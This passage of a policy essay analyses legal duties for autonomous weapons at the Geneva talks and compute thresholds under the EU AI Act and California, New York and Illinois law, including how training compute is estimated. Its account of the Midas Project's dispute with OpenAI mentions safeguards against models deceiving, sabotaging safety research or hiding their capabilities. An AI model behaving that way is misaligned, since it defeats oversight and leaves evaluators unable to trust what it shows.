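In Sari's example, knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that a sensor has found a launcher rather than an ice-cream van. People can complete all four parts before launch if they have chosen the target. They cannot do so with a Harpy, because there is no particular radar to verify at launch. Sari concludes that the duty continues after activation and that the machine has to carry out some of it.

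The ICRC disagrees. As Sari describes its position paper, people must make the legal determinations, and an attack begins when they activate the weapon. They must then be satisfied that every strike it might make will be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and period of operation. Nobody could reasonably make that judgement about a weapon left to roam for days, so the ICRC wants strict limits on targets, duration and area.

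One of those limits shows how an assessment made in advance could work. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it could be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it. A tank's status is much less likely to change between launch and impact.

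Sari objects that the ICRC cannot separate technical tasks from legal ones so neatly, because a weapon that gathers sensor data and matches it to a profile is already doing part of what Article 57 requires. The ICRC also accepts that attackers should keep checking information during an attack where feasible, and when a weapon selects its own target, only the weapon can do this. If people had to make every legal determination before activation, he argues, no autonomous weapon could be used lawfully, yet the ICRC wants to prohibit only some.

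Sari is right that nobody can verify a target the weapon has not yet found. The ICRC could answer that a commander can judge beforehand whether the matching process is reliable enough for a particular area, and that the machine only carries out this judgement. The two positions might lead to the same decision over open sea with no civilians nearby. They differ more in a populated area, where the ICRC would expect the commander to rule out unlawful strikes before launch. Sari would allow some of the checking to happen later, provided the machine can do it adequately.

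He considers what the machine should do when a strike requires a judgement it cannot make. It could hand control back to a person, but this would slow the attack and defeat much of the purpose of using an autonomous weapon. It could also break off the attack. This is technically the least demanding solution, but he admits that it would make the weapon less useful, since it would have to break off even when only civilian property was at risk.

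Under the ICRC's view, an investigator would mainly need to establish what the commander knew and authorised at launch. Under Sari's, they would also need to establish how reliably the weapon had matched objects to its profile. Sari relied on a draft requirement that a weapon's functions be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and treated it as a minimum condition for delegating any task. Human Rights Watch reported that the group later removed these terms, so the final report may lack the safeguards his argument depends on.

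### What an inspection can establish

An inspector who took apart the hypothetical munition would find a camera, a processor, a radio link and a warhead, but a remotely operated munition could contain the same parts. The difference may be a software setting that makes the weapon wait for approval. A government could turn that setting on before an inspection and remove it with an update afterwards.

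The relevant software may not be in the munition. Sari points out that the critical functions can be spread across a weapon and its supporting equipment, so a control station might choose the target. An inspector would then have to examine the whole system, including its communications. Access to the source code would help, though Türkiye has said that nothing in the final report requires states to share it.

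Even with complete access to the code, an inspector can learn only what the system could do. The inspector cannot tell from the hardware whether, in a particular attack, an operator looked at the image, had time to think and was able to refuse. Records might show this if they are complete and genuine.

The best-known allegation of an autonomous attack illustrates the difference. A United Nations Panel of Experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions had been used against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020, and described them as having a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari observes that even if this is accurate, it does not show that the munitions performed the full selection process on board. An inspector could use such a description as evidence of capability under paragraph 25, but would still need to know whether people had determined the targets in that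 attack.

### What "capable" takes in

A capability test doesn't require anyone to prove intent, an advantage the chair implied when objecting to a design test. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers one that "is intended to" engage only targets an operator has selected. A government could describe the hypothetical munition in those terms even if its software allowed it to attack on its own. Under a capability test, that description would not settle how the munition is classified.

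The disadvantage is that the test covers many weapons that armed forces already use. Besides the Harpy and the Phalanx, Sari lists the Dutch Goalkeeper gun, the German MANTIS air-defence system and the Israeli HAROP munition as similar systems. During the drafting, some delegations wanted a narrower characterization because they feared regulating weapons that states already use lawfully. The fear is reasonable if classification is likely to lead to tighter rules later. At present, however, including the Phalanx would not force any navy to remove it, and a weapon outside the characterization is still subject to humanitarian law, as France's delegate pointed out.

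A weapon's capability depends on its software, which poses a harder problem. If "capable" refers only to the weapon's current configuration, a government can take it out of the class by disabling a mode and put it back with an update. If the word also covers whatever the hardware could do with different software, it might include almost any armed drone with a camera and enough computing power. A middle reading would include installed modes that a crew can switch on. That seems the most natural use of the word, and it would cover the hypothetical munition unless an operator determined the target. But the chair's recorded understandings do not cover dormant modes or future updates, so two observers could honestly choose different readings.

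### Duties that stay open once the scope is settled

Even if the observers agree that the characterization covers both the Phalanx and the Harpy, they still have to decide whether the people using these weapons have met their duties. The draft under discussion in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", as quoted by ThePrint. Under this phrase, the right amount of control depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

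A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, usually with few civilians nearby. A captain who turns on automatic mode when an attack seems likely, and can turn it off, might well be exercising appropriate control. A Harpy that searches for radars near a town for several hours probably requires more control, such as a smaller search area or a way to cancel the mission. But the agreed wording sets no limit on the size of the area or the length of the search, so two competent officers could choose different limits.

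Sari reports repeated complaints from delegations that the concept was vague and that people in the room understood it differently. He would still rather leave it open than adopt a shallow definition, which could mislead states when they work out the details. This is a fair defence of a standard that must cover very different weapons, but leaving the concept open lets each government decide, at least at first, what its own forces must do.

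The June 2026 draft also required a responsible chain of command, "including ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari says this phrase could mean either that a person must answer for the assessment or that a person must make every part of it personally. He accepts only the first reading and associates the second with the ICRC, so their disagreement about Article 57 extends to what this duty requires.

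Some of the drafting made the duties more concrete. In its working paper, the ICRC praised the specific measures on human judgement and control in paragraph 36 of the July draft and urged states to keep that level of detail. It also regretted that the draft no longer limited the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. That restriction would have been among the easier ones to apply, since observers can usually agree on whether something is a warship. According to a United Nations transcript, when the chair presented his revised draft on 3 September, he acknowledged that some delegations thought terms in paragraph 39 had no shared interpretation. He added clarifications, but the British delegate still expected that legal and technical experts would have to work out what the principles in the text meant.

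States were already interpreting the duties differently that week. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said the report does not rule out autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. She also noted that Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I. Cameroon's delegate had argued a few days earlier that human design and programming are not enough to establish meaningful control at the moment a weapon uses force. Türkiye might therefore accept a Harpy launch because an officer had approved the mission, while Cameroon might ask what control anyone had when the munition began its dive.

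## Where compute thresholds appear in law and what crossing one triggers

Legislators use compute thresholds to decide which developers have legal duties. The main examples, in European and American law, range from 10²³ to 10²⁶ operations. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would reach 10²³ operations in under three hours, 10²⁵ in less than twelve days, and 10²⁶ in about four months.

| Rule | Value | What happens above it | Status |
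|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ | The model is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission | In force |
| European Commission guidelines, July 2025 | 10²³, plus certain kinds of output | The model probably counts as general-purpose | Current guidance, not binding |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The developer has safety and reporting duties | In force since January 2026 |
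| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10²⁶ | Much the same as in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit for large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to report to the Commerce Department | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
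| US AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | 10²⁶ | Exporting the model's weights would have required a licence | The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it |

All seven thresholds are triggers rather than limits. The Diffusion Rule covered only closed models, whose developers have not published the weights (the internal values that training adjusts). Both federal measures lapsed because a new administration disagreed with the policy, not because anyone had shown that the threshold didn't work. The three state laws kept the executive order's figure and its phrase "integer or floating-point operations".

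### What the American laws require

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California's law covers anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of a model above the threshold, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A developer can therefore come under the law before its model is finished. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists the main duties as publishing a framework for managing the risks of their models, assessing catastrophic risks and publishing transparency reports.

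Smaller companies above the compute threshold have some duties too. Any frontier developer must report a safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. To reduce opposition, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers as those that spent more than $5 million on compute for a single model and more than $100 million in total. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act uses California's revenue test instead. The act's 10²⁶ threshold for models matches California's and applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty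 for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An earlier version covered models made by distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final version excludes them.

Illinois requires more evidence of compliance than California or New York. From 2028, large developers must pay an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, a duty that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as new. The state's emergency management agency administers the law. The law's definition of catastrophic risk is almost the same as California's and New York's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. It covers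 a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

That definition also contains numbers, but they do little to help an auditor check compliance. The auditor can't count the casualties of an event that hasn't happened, and has to judge whether the developer should have foreseen it. In all three states, crossing a precise threshold triggers duties that depend heavily on judgement.

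Congress might replace this arrangement. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would set a uniform national standard with duties that vary by the developer's size, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

### The case for compute as a filter

In the most developed defence of these thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that training compute is currently the best single measure for finding general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention.

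Their first reason is that compute correlates with capability. Researchers have repeatedly found that language models predict text more accurately as training compute rises, and that the improvement follows a fairly regular curve. Models that predict text better also tend to do better at other tasks, including some that could cause harm. The correlation is not perfect, but exceptional capabilities are more likely in models trained with a lot of compute than in those trained with little.

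A developer can also express compute as a single figure and compare it with a threshold, whereas two evaluators testing a model for dangerous knowledge of chemistry may choose different questions and disagree about what a good answer proves. The developer can estimate that figure before training starts, because it has to plan how many chips it needs and for how long, but evaluators can't test a model until it exists.

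Heim and Koessler add that training runs generally cost more when they use more compute. A developer that can afford a very large run can usually also afford lawyers and safety evaluations, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler also argue that outsiders can verify how much compute a developer used, for example with help from the companies that rent out the chips.

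Regulators could use measures other than compute. Estimates of risk would be closest to what they care about, but nobody has a reliable way to produce them. Capability tests are more direct than compute, but they are costly and come late in a model's development. The number of parameters and the amount of training data are easy to state, but each captures only part of what went into the model. "Effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for better training methods, may track capability more closely but is harder to measure.

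Since the argument is comparative, it can succeed even if compute is a fairly poor proxy, provided the other measures are worse for this purpose. Heim and Koessler recommend compute as an initial filter for choosing which models regulators examine, and they advise against using it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. If the filter flags a harmless model, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing. Their case is weaker for dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because it depends on the correlation holding for future models as well as past ones.

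### What happens in Europe above 10²⁵

The EU's lawmakers used compute largely as Heim and Koessler recommend. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, which places it in the systemic-risk class. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, for example, would fall into that class. The threshold was still 10²⁵ on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

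The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the company may submit arguments with its notification that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it must reject them, and the model stays in the class. Arguing this is difficult in practice for a company that notifies before training ends, because it may have to rely on forecasts or on tests of an unfinished model.

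The legal commentary *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider's rebuttal has to rest on what the model can do. Showing that it used its chips wastefully would not be enough unless the provider could also show that the model was less capable as a result. The threshold therefore mainly determines who bears the burden of proof. Above 10²⁵, the provider must persuade the Commission that its model is not a systemic risk.

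Below 10²⁵, the Commission can still designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, lists criteria such as the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission weighs these together, and the recital gives no formula for doing so. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons.

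Providers whose models fall below the threshold may also have to assess those models' capabilities. The duty to notify applies to any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, and compute is only one way to establish that a model has them. A developer that trained an exceptionally capable model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations might still have to report it.

The EU's compute threshold is therefore a rule backed by a standard. It has little of what Schauer calls entrenchment, because the Commission can include models below the threshold and exclude models above it. Including models below it is also less surprising than it would be under a number alone, because Article 51 expressly allows the Commission to do so.

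The American state laws are more rigid. California's definition excludes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations however capable it is, and includes one trained with well over 10²⁶ even if it turns out to be useless. Companies can therefore tell more easily whether the state laws apply to them, but the laws also depend more on compute being a good proxy for capability.

### The lower European threshold

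An earlier question is whether a model is general-purpose at all. The AI Act defines such models by their generality and the range of tasks they can perform competently. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicative criterion that is easier to check. Under it, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The draft threshold was 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so the final one covers fewer models.

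The criterion is only indicative. As the law firm Freshfields explains, a model may exceed 10²³ and still fall outside the definition if it does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech or enlarging images. A model below 10²³ may count if it is general and competent enough. The developer and the Commission still have to discuss what "general" means for a borderline model, much as the delegates in Geneva discussed what "identify" means, but they can avoid that discussion in most other cases by using the number.

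### Whether 10²⁵ is still the right number

According to the recital, high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The standard therefore moves whenever somebody releases a better model, but the compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. In 2023, when lawmakers were settling the Act, only a few models came near 10²⁵. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Experts and European governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

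The Commission can change the number by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within a set period. Article 51 obliges it to act "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, which leaves the Commission to judge when that is. A Commission question-and-answer page mentions changing the value or introducing additional thresholds. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities.

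The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also amended the AI Act itself in July. It postponed many duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, but the rules for general-purpose models continued as planned, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This revision, too, left the figure of 10²⁵ unchanged.

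The recital names algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for adjusting the threshold, but it is not obvious whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch every model above that level. If the aim is to single out the leaders, cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because more companies can pass 10²⁵ with models that are no longer among the best. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities fits the second aim better. But a model remains just as dangerous after a competitor trains a stronger one, so a regulator mainly concerned with danger would have reason to leave the threshold unchanged.

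If the Commission leaves the threshold unchanged, the rebuttal procedure will have to settle more cases. The word "exceptionally" suggests that lawmakers expected few companies to contest the presumption. But if dozens of models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and many are well behind the leaders, the providers of those weaker models will have good arguments, and officials will have to judge capabilities case by case, which the threshold was meant to avoid.

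### The military exclusion

These European rules have little bearing on the weapons discussed in Geneva. Article 2 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever carries out those activities. The exclusion would normally cover the software in a loitering munition, however much compute went into it.

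The word "exclusively" leaves some cases open. A company might sell the same general-purpose model to the public and to an army. The exclusion applies to AI systems "in so far" as they have a military use, so the company would probably keep its duties for the public version while the army's targeting system stayed outside the Act. An analysis on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, covers a related problem: national security is hard to tell from public security, for instance when police and intelligence services use similar tools. A compute count cannot resolve either problem, since both depend on what people use the system for.

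### Proposals for a limit

Some researchers want a number that developers may not exceed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development, published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It uses three values:

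- Training runs above 10²² operations would be subject to monitoring.
- Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be prohibited.
- Post-training above 10²³ operations would be prohibited for models that already existed when the agreement took effect.

The upper limit is a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the US thresholds. If it had applied from the start, no developer could lawfully have trained any of the models that the EU now presumes to pose systemic risk.

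The drafters chose the monitoring threshold partly so that people would not cross it by accident. Sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations, and a hobbyist would not use that much computing without noticing. The same chips would need almost two years to perform 10²⁴. The separate limit on post-training addresses models whose developers have already published the weights. Governments cannot stop people from running copies of these models, but the drafters think governments can prevent large modifications.

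The drafters write in their notes on the article that they would prefer to limit training according to what the finished system can do. They face the difficulty that Heim and Koessler describe, which is more serious for a prohibition than for a trigger. A regulator can use a trigger to choose which models to test, but enforcing a limit means stopping the run before there is a model to test, so the developer has no results to rebut the presumption of danger. Over-inclusion also does more harm under a limit, because a harmless model above it is never built.

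On the other hand, a limit is simpler to apply once somebody has an accurate count. A training run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations would in itself violate the MIRI draft, whereas California's Attorney General would still have to show that the developer of a run a hundred times larger had neglected some duty.

Before MIRI's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium, borrowing principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) concentrates on preventing violations. It suggests that governments restrict access to chips through licences and export controls, or regulate the hardware so that large clusters work only for authorised users. The oil pollution treaties also used equipment to prevent violations, by requiring separate ballast tanks. None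 of these proposals has legal force, and accepting one would require a government to give up much more than California's legislature did when it required companies to publish documents.

### A dispute that the number did not prevent

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These were meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. OpenAI had treated the new model as high-risk in cybersecurity, but the Midas Project said the company did not appear to have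 put the safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report it had published with the model, which was meant to clarify the passage. According to Fortune, the report said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The Midas Project had read the framework as requiring them for high cybersecurity risk alone.

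OpenAI's reply concerned the wording of its framework, not the model's compute or the company's revenue. The threshold had brought a developer under the law without a dispute over scope. But even an exact count of operations would not show whether the framework required one condition or two. The disagreement is similar to the one in Geneva over whether a weapon must identify, select and engage a target to count as autonomous, or if fewer functions are enough.

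OpenAI also wrote the disputed words itself. California's legislature required developers to write frameworks and left much of the content to them, so a company can be accused of breaching a duty it wrote. In Geneva, the chair explained paragraph 25 before delegates adopted it, and any of them could have objected, whereas OpenAI published its clarification together with the model it applied to. A critic could fairly say that OpenAI narrowed a promise when it became inconvenient, while OpenAI could answer that it had only explained what it meant all along. The published exchange doesn't settle which account is right. Only California's Attorney General can bring a case for civil penalties under SB 53, and a judge in such a case would have to interpret the framework much as judges interpret any other disputed text.

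## How training compute is counted

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, neither side had to show how many operations had gone into the model. A developer closer to a threshold does need a figure, which it will usually estimate rather than measure directly. It can base the estimate on the model's design and the amount of training text, or on the chips used and how long they ran. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accepts both methods.

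### Estimating from the model's design

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each training token, the software first runs the model forwards to predict the next token. This forward pass uses each parameter, or weight, in one multiplication and one addition, so it requires about two operations per parameter.

The software then works backwards through the model's layers to find out how to improve the prediction. At each layer it calculates how that layer's parameters contributed to the error, and also what error signal to send to the layer before. Each of these calculations costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations per parameter. The total is six:

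training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Repeated text counts every time the model processes it. In one of the annex's worked examples, a model processed 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the calculation uses about 10 trillion tokens.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the inputs for one of its models in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters for any given token. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

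6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Mistakenly entering all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold. The annex's wording makes this mistake somewhat easier, because it defines the symbol in its formula as the total number of parameters. But the annex offers that formula only for certain dense models, in which every parameter is active. Its more general method multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which for V3 means using only the active parameters.

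The factor of six is an approximation. It leaves out most of the computation for attention, the part of the model that compares each token with others in the text, and this computation grows with the length of the text. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, which raises the model's total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The formula gives 222 billion per token, about a tenth too low. For a dense model with 72 billion parameters, the paper reports 394 billion operations per token, while the formula gives 432 billion, about a tenth too high.

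### Estimating from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the average share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100 percent in practice, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. DeepSeek reports that V3's pre-training, the main training run, took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or about 9.6 × 10⁹ chip-seconds.

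A chip's peak speed depends on numerical precision, or how many bits it uses for each number. An H800 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and roughly twice as many on 8-bit numbers.

| Precision assumed | Total at full speed | Utilisation implied by 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Estimate if utilisation were 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 8-bit | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 17% | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |

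DeepSeek performed the same number of operations whichever row one uses. V3's training mixed 8-bit arithmetic with more precise formats, so neither peak speed applies to the whole run. The European Commission assumes 50 percent utilisation in both of its hardware examples. An outsider who applied that figure to the 8-bit peak would get an estimate just below 10²⁵ operations, almost three times the estimate based on the model's design.

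Newer number formats could make this harder. DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), describes storing some parameters in 4 bits. Current chips run the resulting mix of 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic no faster than 8-bit arithmetic, but future chips could in theory be a third more efficient at it. The same report gives the compute needed to run the models in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", which adjusts the count for precision. Under the Commission's annex, developers counting training compute must instead give every operation the same weight, whatever its precision.

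DeepSeek's engineers also report two utilisation figures for the same V3 training set-up, 38.9 and 43.7 percent of the 16-bit peak. A language model may use only earlier tokens to predict the next one, so about half of the possible comparisons between tokens in the attention calculation serve no purpose. Only the higher figure counts that half. Applied to V3's chip-hours, the two figures give 3.7 × 10²⁴ and 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations, and the annex does not specify which to use.

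The lower result matches the 3.7 × 10²⁴ calculated from Zhao and colleagues' figure for operations per token, but it doesn't independently confirm it, because the engineers needed the model's operation count to work out utilisation. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours would have to assume a utilisation rate, and a range of 30 to 50 percent of the 16-bit peak would give 2.8 × 10²⁴ to 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations. This spread doesn't matter for V3, since even 4.7 × 10²⁴ is less than half the EU threshold.

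### What the European guidelines count

Neither formula specifies which computations to count toward a model's total. DeepSeek's total for V3 includes 119,000 chip-hours for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, but leaves out earlier research and experiments. A regulator needs a rule on what to include, or two developers could do the same work and report different totals.

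The AI Act's preamble counts compute used to make a model more capable before it is deployed, such as for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. From this, the European Commission derives a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, including compute used in post-training. The rule seems to cover the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, which rewards successful ones, although the annex does not mention them.

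Synthetic data is training data generated by another model or an earlier version of the same model. If the data is not publicly accessible, the developer must count the forward passes that produced it, including those for discarded samples. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text.

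A developer that averages the weights of several models, or starts from existing weights, must also count the compute used to produce those weights. If a company trained V3's published weights with another 7 × 10²⁴ operations, its total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵.

The annex also lists compute that developers may leave out:

- tests that do not improve the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
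- research that helps only through what people learn from it, and failed experiments in generating data;
- the training of a parent model whose outputs the developer uses for distillation;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- repeated calculations that save memory.

It is less clear whether discarded training runs count. If a developer abandons a run and starts from scratch, the final model benefits only from what the developer learned, so the research exemption probably applies. If the developer resumes from a copy saved before the run went wrong, the compute used up to that copy counts, but the discarded compute after it probably does not. DeepSeek reported no such rollbacks for V3.

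All of this concerns the threshold of 10²⁵. For the lower threshold of 10²³, which indicates whether a model is general-purpose, the annex counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. Generating synthetic data would therefore count towards the higher threshold but not the lower one.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) think these exemptions are too generous. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, they want developers to count all the compute used in developing the final system, including discarded branches and the training of parent models. The Commission's draft had counted parent models, but the final version does not. Casper, Bailey and Schreier would mostly exempt openly available resources, so the company that built on V3's weights would generally count only its own 7 × 10²⁴ operations. They would also exempt work done purely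 to reduce risks, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Under the annex, this training counts because it changes the model's parameters.

### When another company modifies the model

Further work by the original developer always adds to the same model's total. When a different company modifies a model, the European Commission uses an indicator to decide whether that company becomes responsible for the result: whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's compute. The Commission chose a ratio because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more operations.

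For an original model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the limit is 10²⁵. If the modifying company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ if the original model is in the systemic-risk class. A company that used 5 × 10²⁴ operations to modify this model would therefore exceed the limit only if it could neither find out nor estimate the original figure. The original developer could change the company's legal position by disclosing that figure. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet the criterion.

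### California's shorter wording

California's SB 53 has a much shorter counting rule. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". The definition does not mention synthetic data.

| Item | EU, towards 10²⁵ | California, towards 10²⁶ |
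|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Private synthetic data | Generating it counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Merged or inherited weights | Their training counts | Not mentioned |
| Parent models in distillation | Training them need not count | Not mentioned |
| Type of arithmetic | Floating-point, at any precision | Integer or floating-point |
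| Permitted error | 30% of the reported estimate | Not mentioned |

A Californian developer could argue that generating data is not part of a "training run". The Attorney General could reply that the law lists what the total includes but doesn't state that the list is complete. A court would have to decide. The European annex answers the question clearly, but it isn't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it could reject the annex's answer.

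California's SB 53 counts both integer and floating-point operations, while Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers only to floating-point operations. Chips can do some of the arithmetic in AI models with integers. A developer that relied heavily on integer arithmetic might therefore claim that some of its computation did not count under the AI Act, although that would fit badly with the Commission's general rule.

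### An invented model near the threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 60 billion active parameters on 22 trillion tokens. The design formula gives 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training. Reinforcement learning adds 1.5 × 10²⁴, for a total of 9.4 × 10²⁴, which is still below the EU threshold.

Some of the training text was synthetic. A larger model with 200 billion active parameters generated 3 trillion tokens for the company. Generating text requires only forward passes, at two operations per parameter:

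2 × (200 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

Counting the data generation brings the total to 1.06 × 10²⁵. The model crosses the threshold only if the company must count this item, which the European annex requires when the data is private. If the data is publicly accessible, the total for the same model is 9.4 × 10²⁴. If the larger model generated 6 trillion tokens and the company kept the better 3 trillion, the item doubles and the total rises to about 1.2 × 10²⁵.

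Under the annex, the company counts the compute used to run the larger model but not the compute used to train it. If that model had been trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training would have taken 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than everything else in the example combined. Casper and colleagues would include those operations if the company had trained the larger model itself. The same project therefore comes to 9.4 × 10²⁴, 1.06 × 10²⁵ or 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations, depending on the rule.

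Two accountants with perfect records could still disagree about this model's training compute if they had no counting rule, because they would know how many operations each activity took but not which activities to add up. The uncertainty is similar to the one over "identify" in Geneva, and drafters can remove either by choosing a meaning and writing it down. An explanation of "identify" would still have to be applied to each new weapon, while a rule that private synthetic data counts leaves little to argue about once somebody has established that the data is private.

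Casper and colleagues admit that some grey areas are inevitable because companies never keep their research entirely separate from their products. For example, a training experiment may teach the engineers something and also produce data that they later use. For such cases, Casper and colleagues propose itemised reports in which the developer lists each activity, its compute and the reason for including or excluding it. The developer would still have to use its judgement, but a regulator could see where it had done so.

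### The error that remains

Even with a complete counting rule, developers would still have to estimate each item. The European Commission lets them use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions and uncertainties. Notifications give the figure to two significant digits, as in "2.3 × 10²⁵", which suggests more precision than this margin guarantees.

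If the invented company reports 1.06 × 10²⁵, the true figure may be anywhere from 7.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵. A company whose true figure is 1.06 × 10²⁵ could also honestly estimate 8.2 × 10²⁴, which is within the permitted error, and see no reason to notify the Commission.

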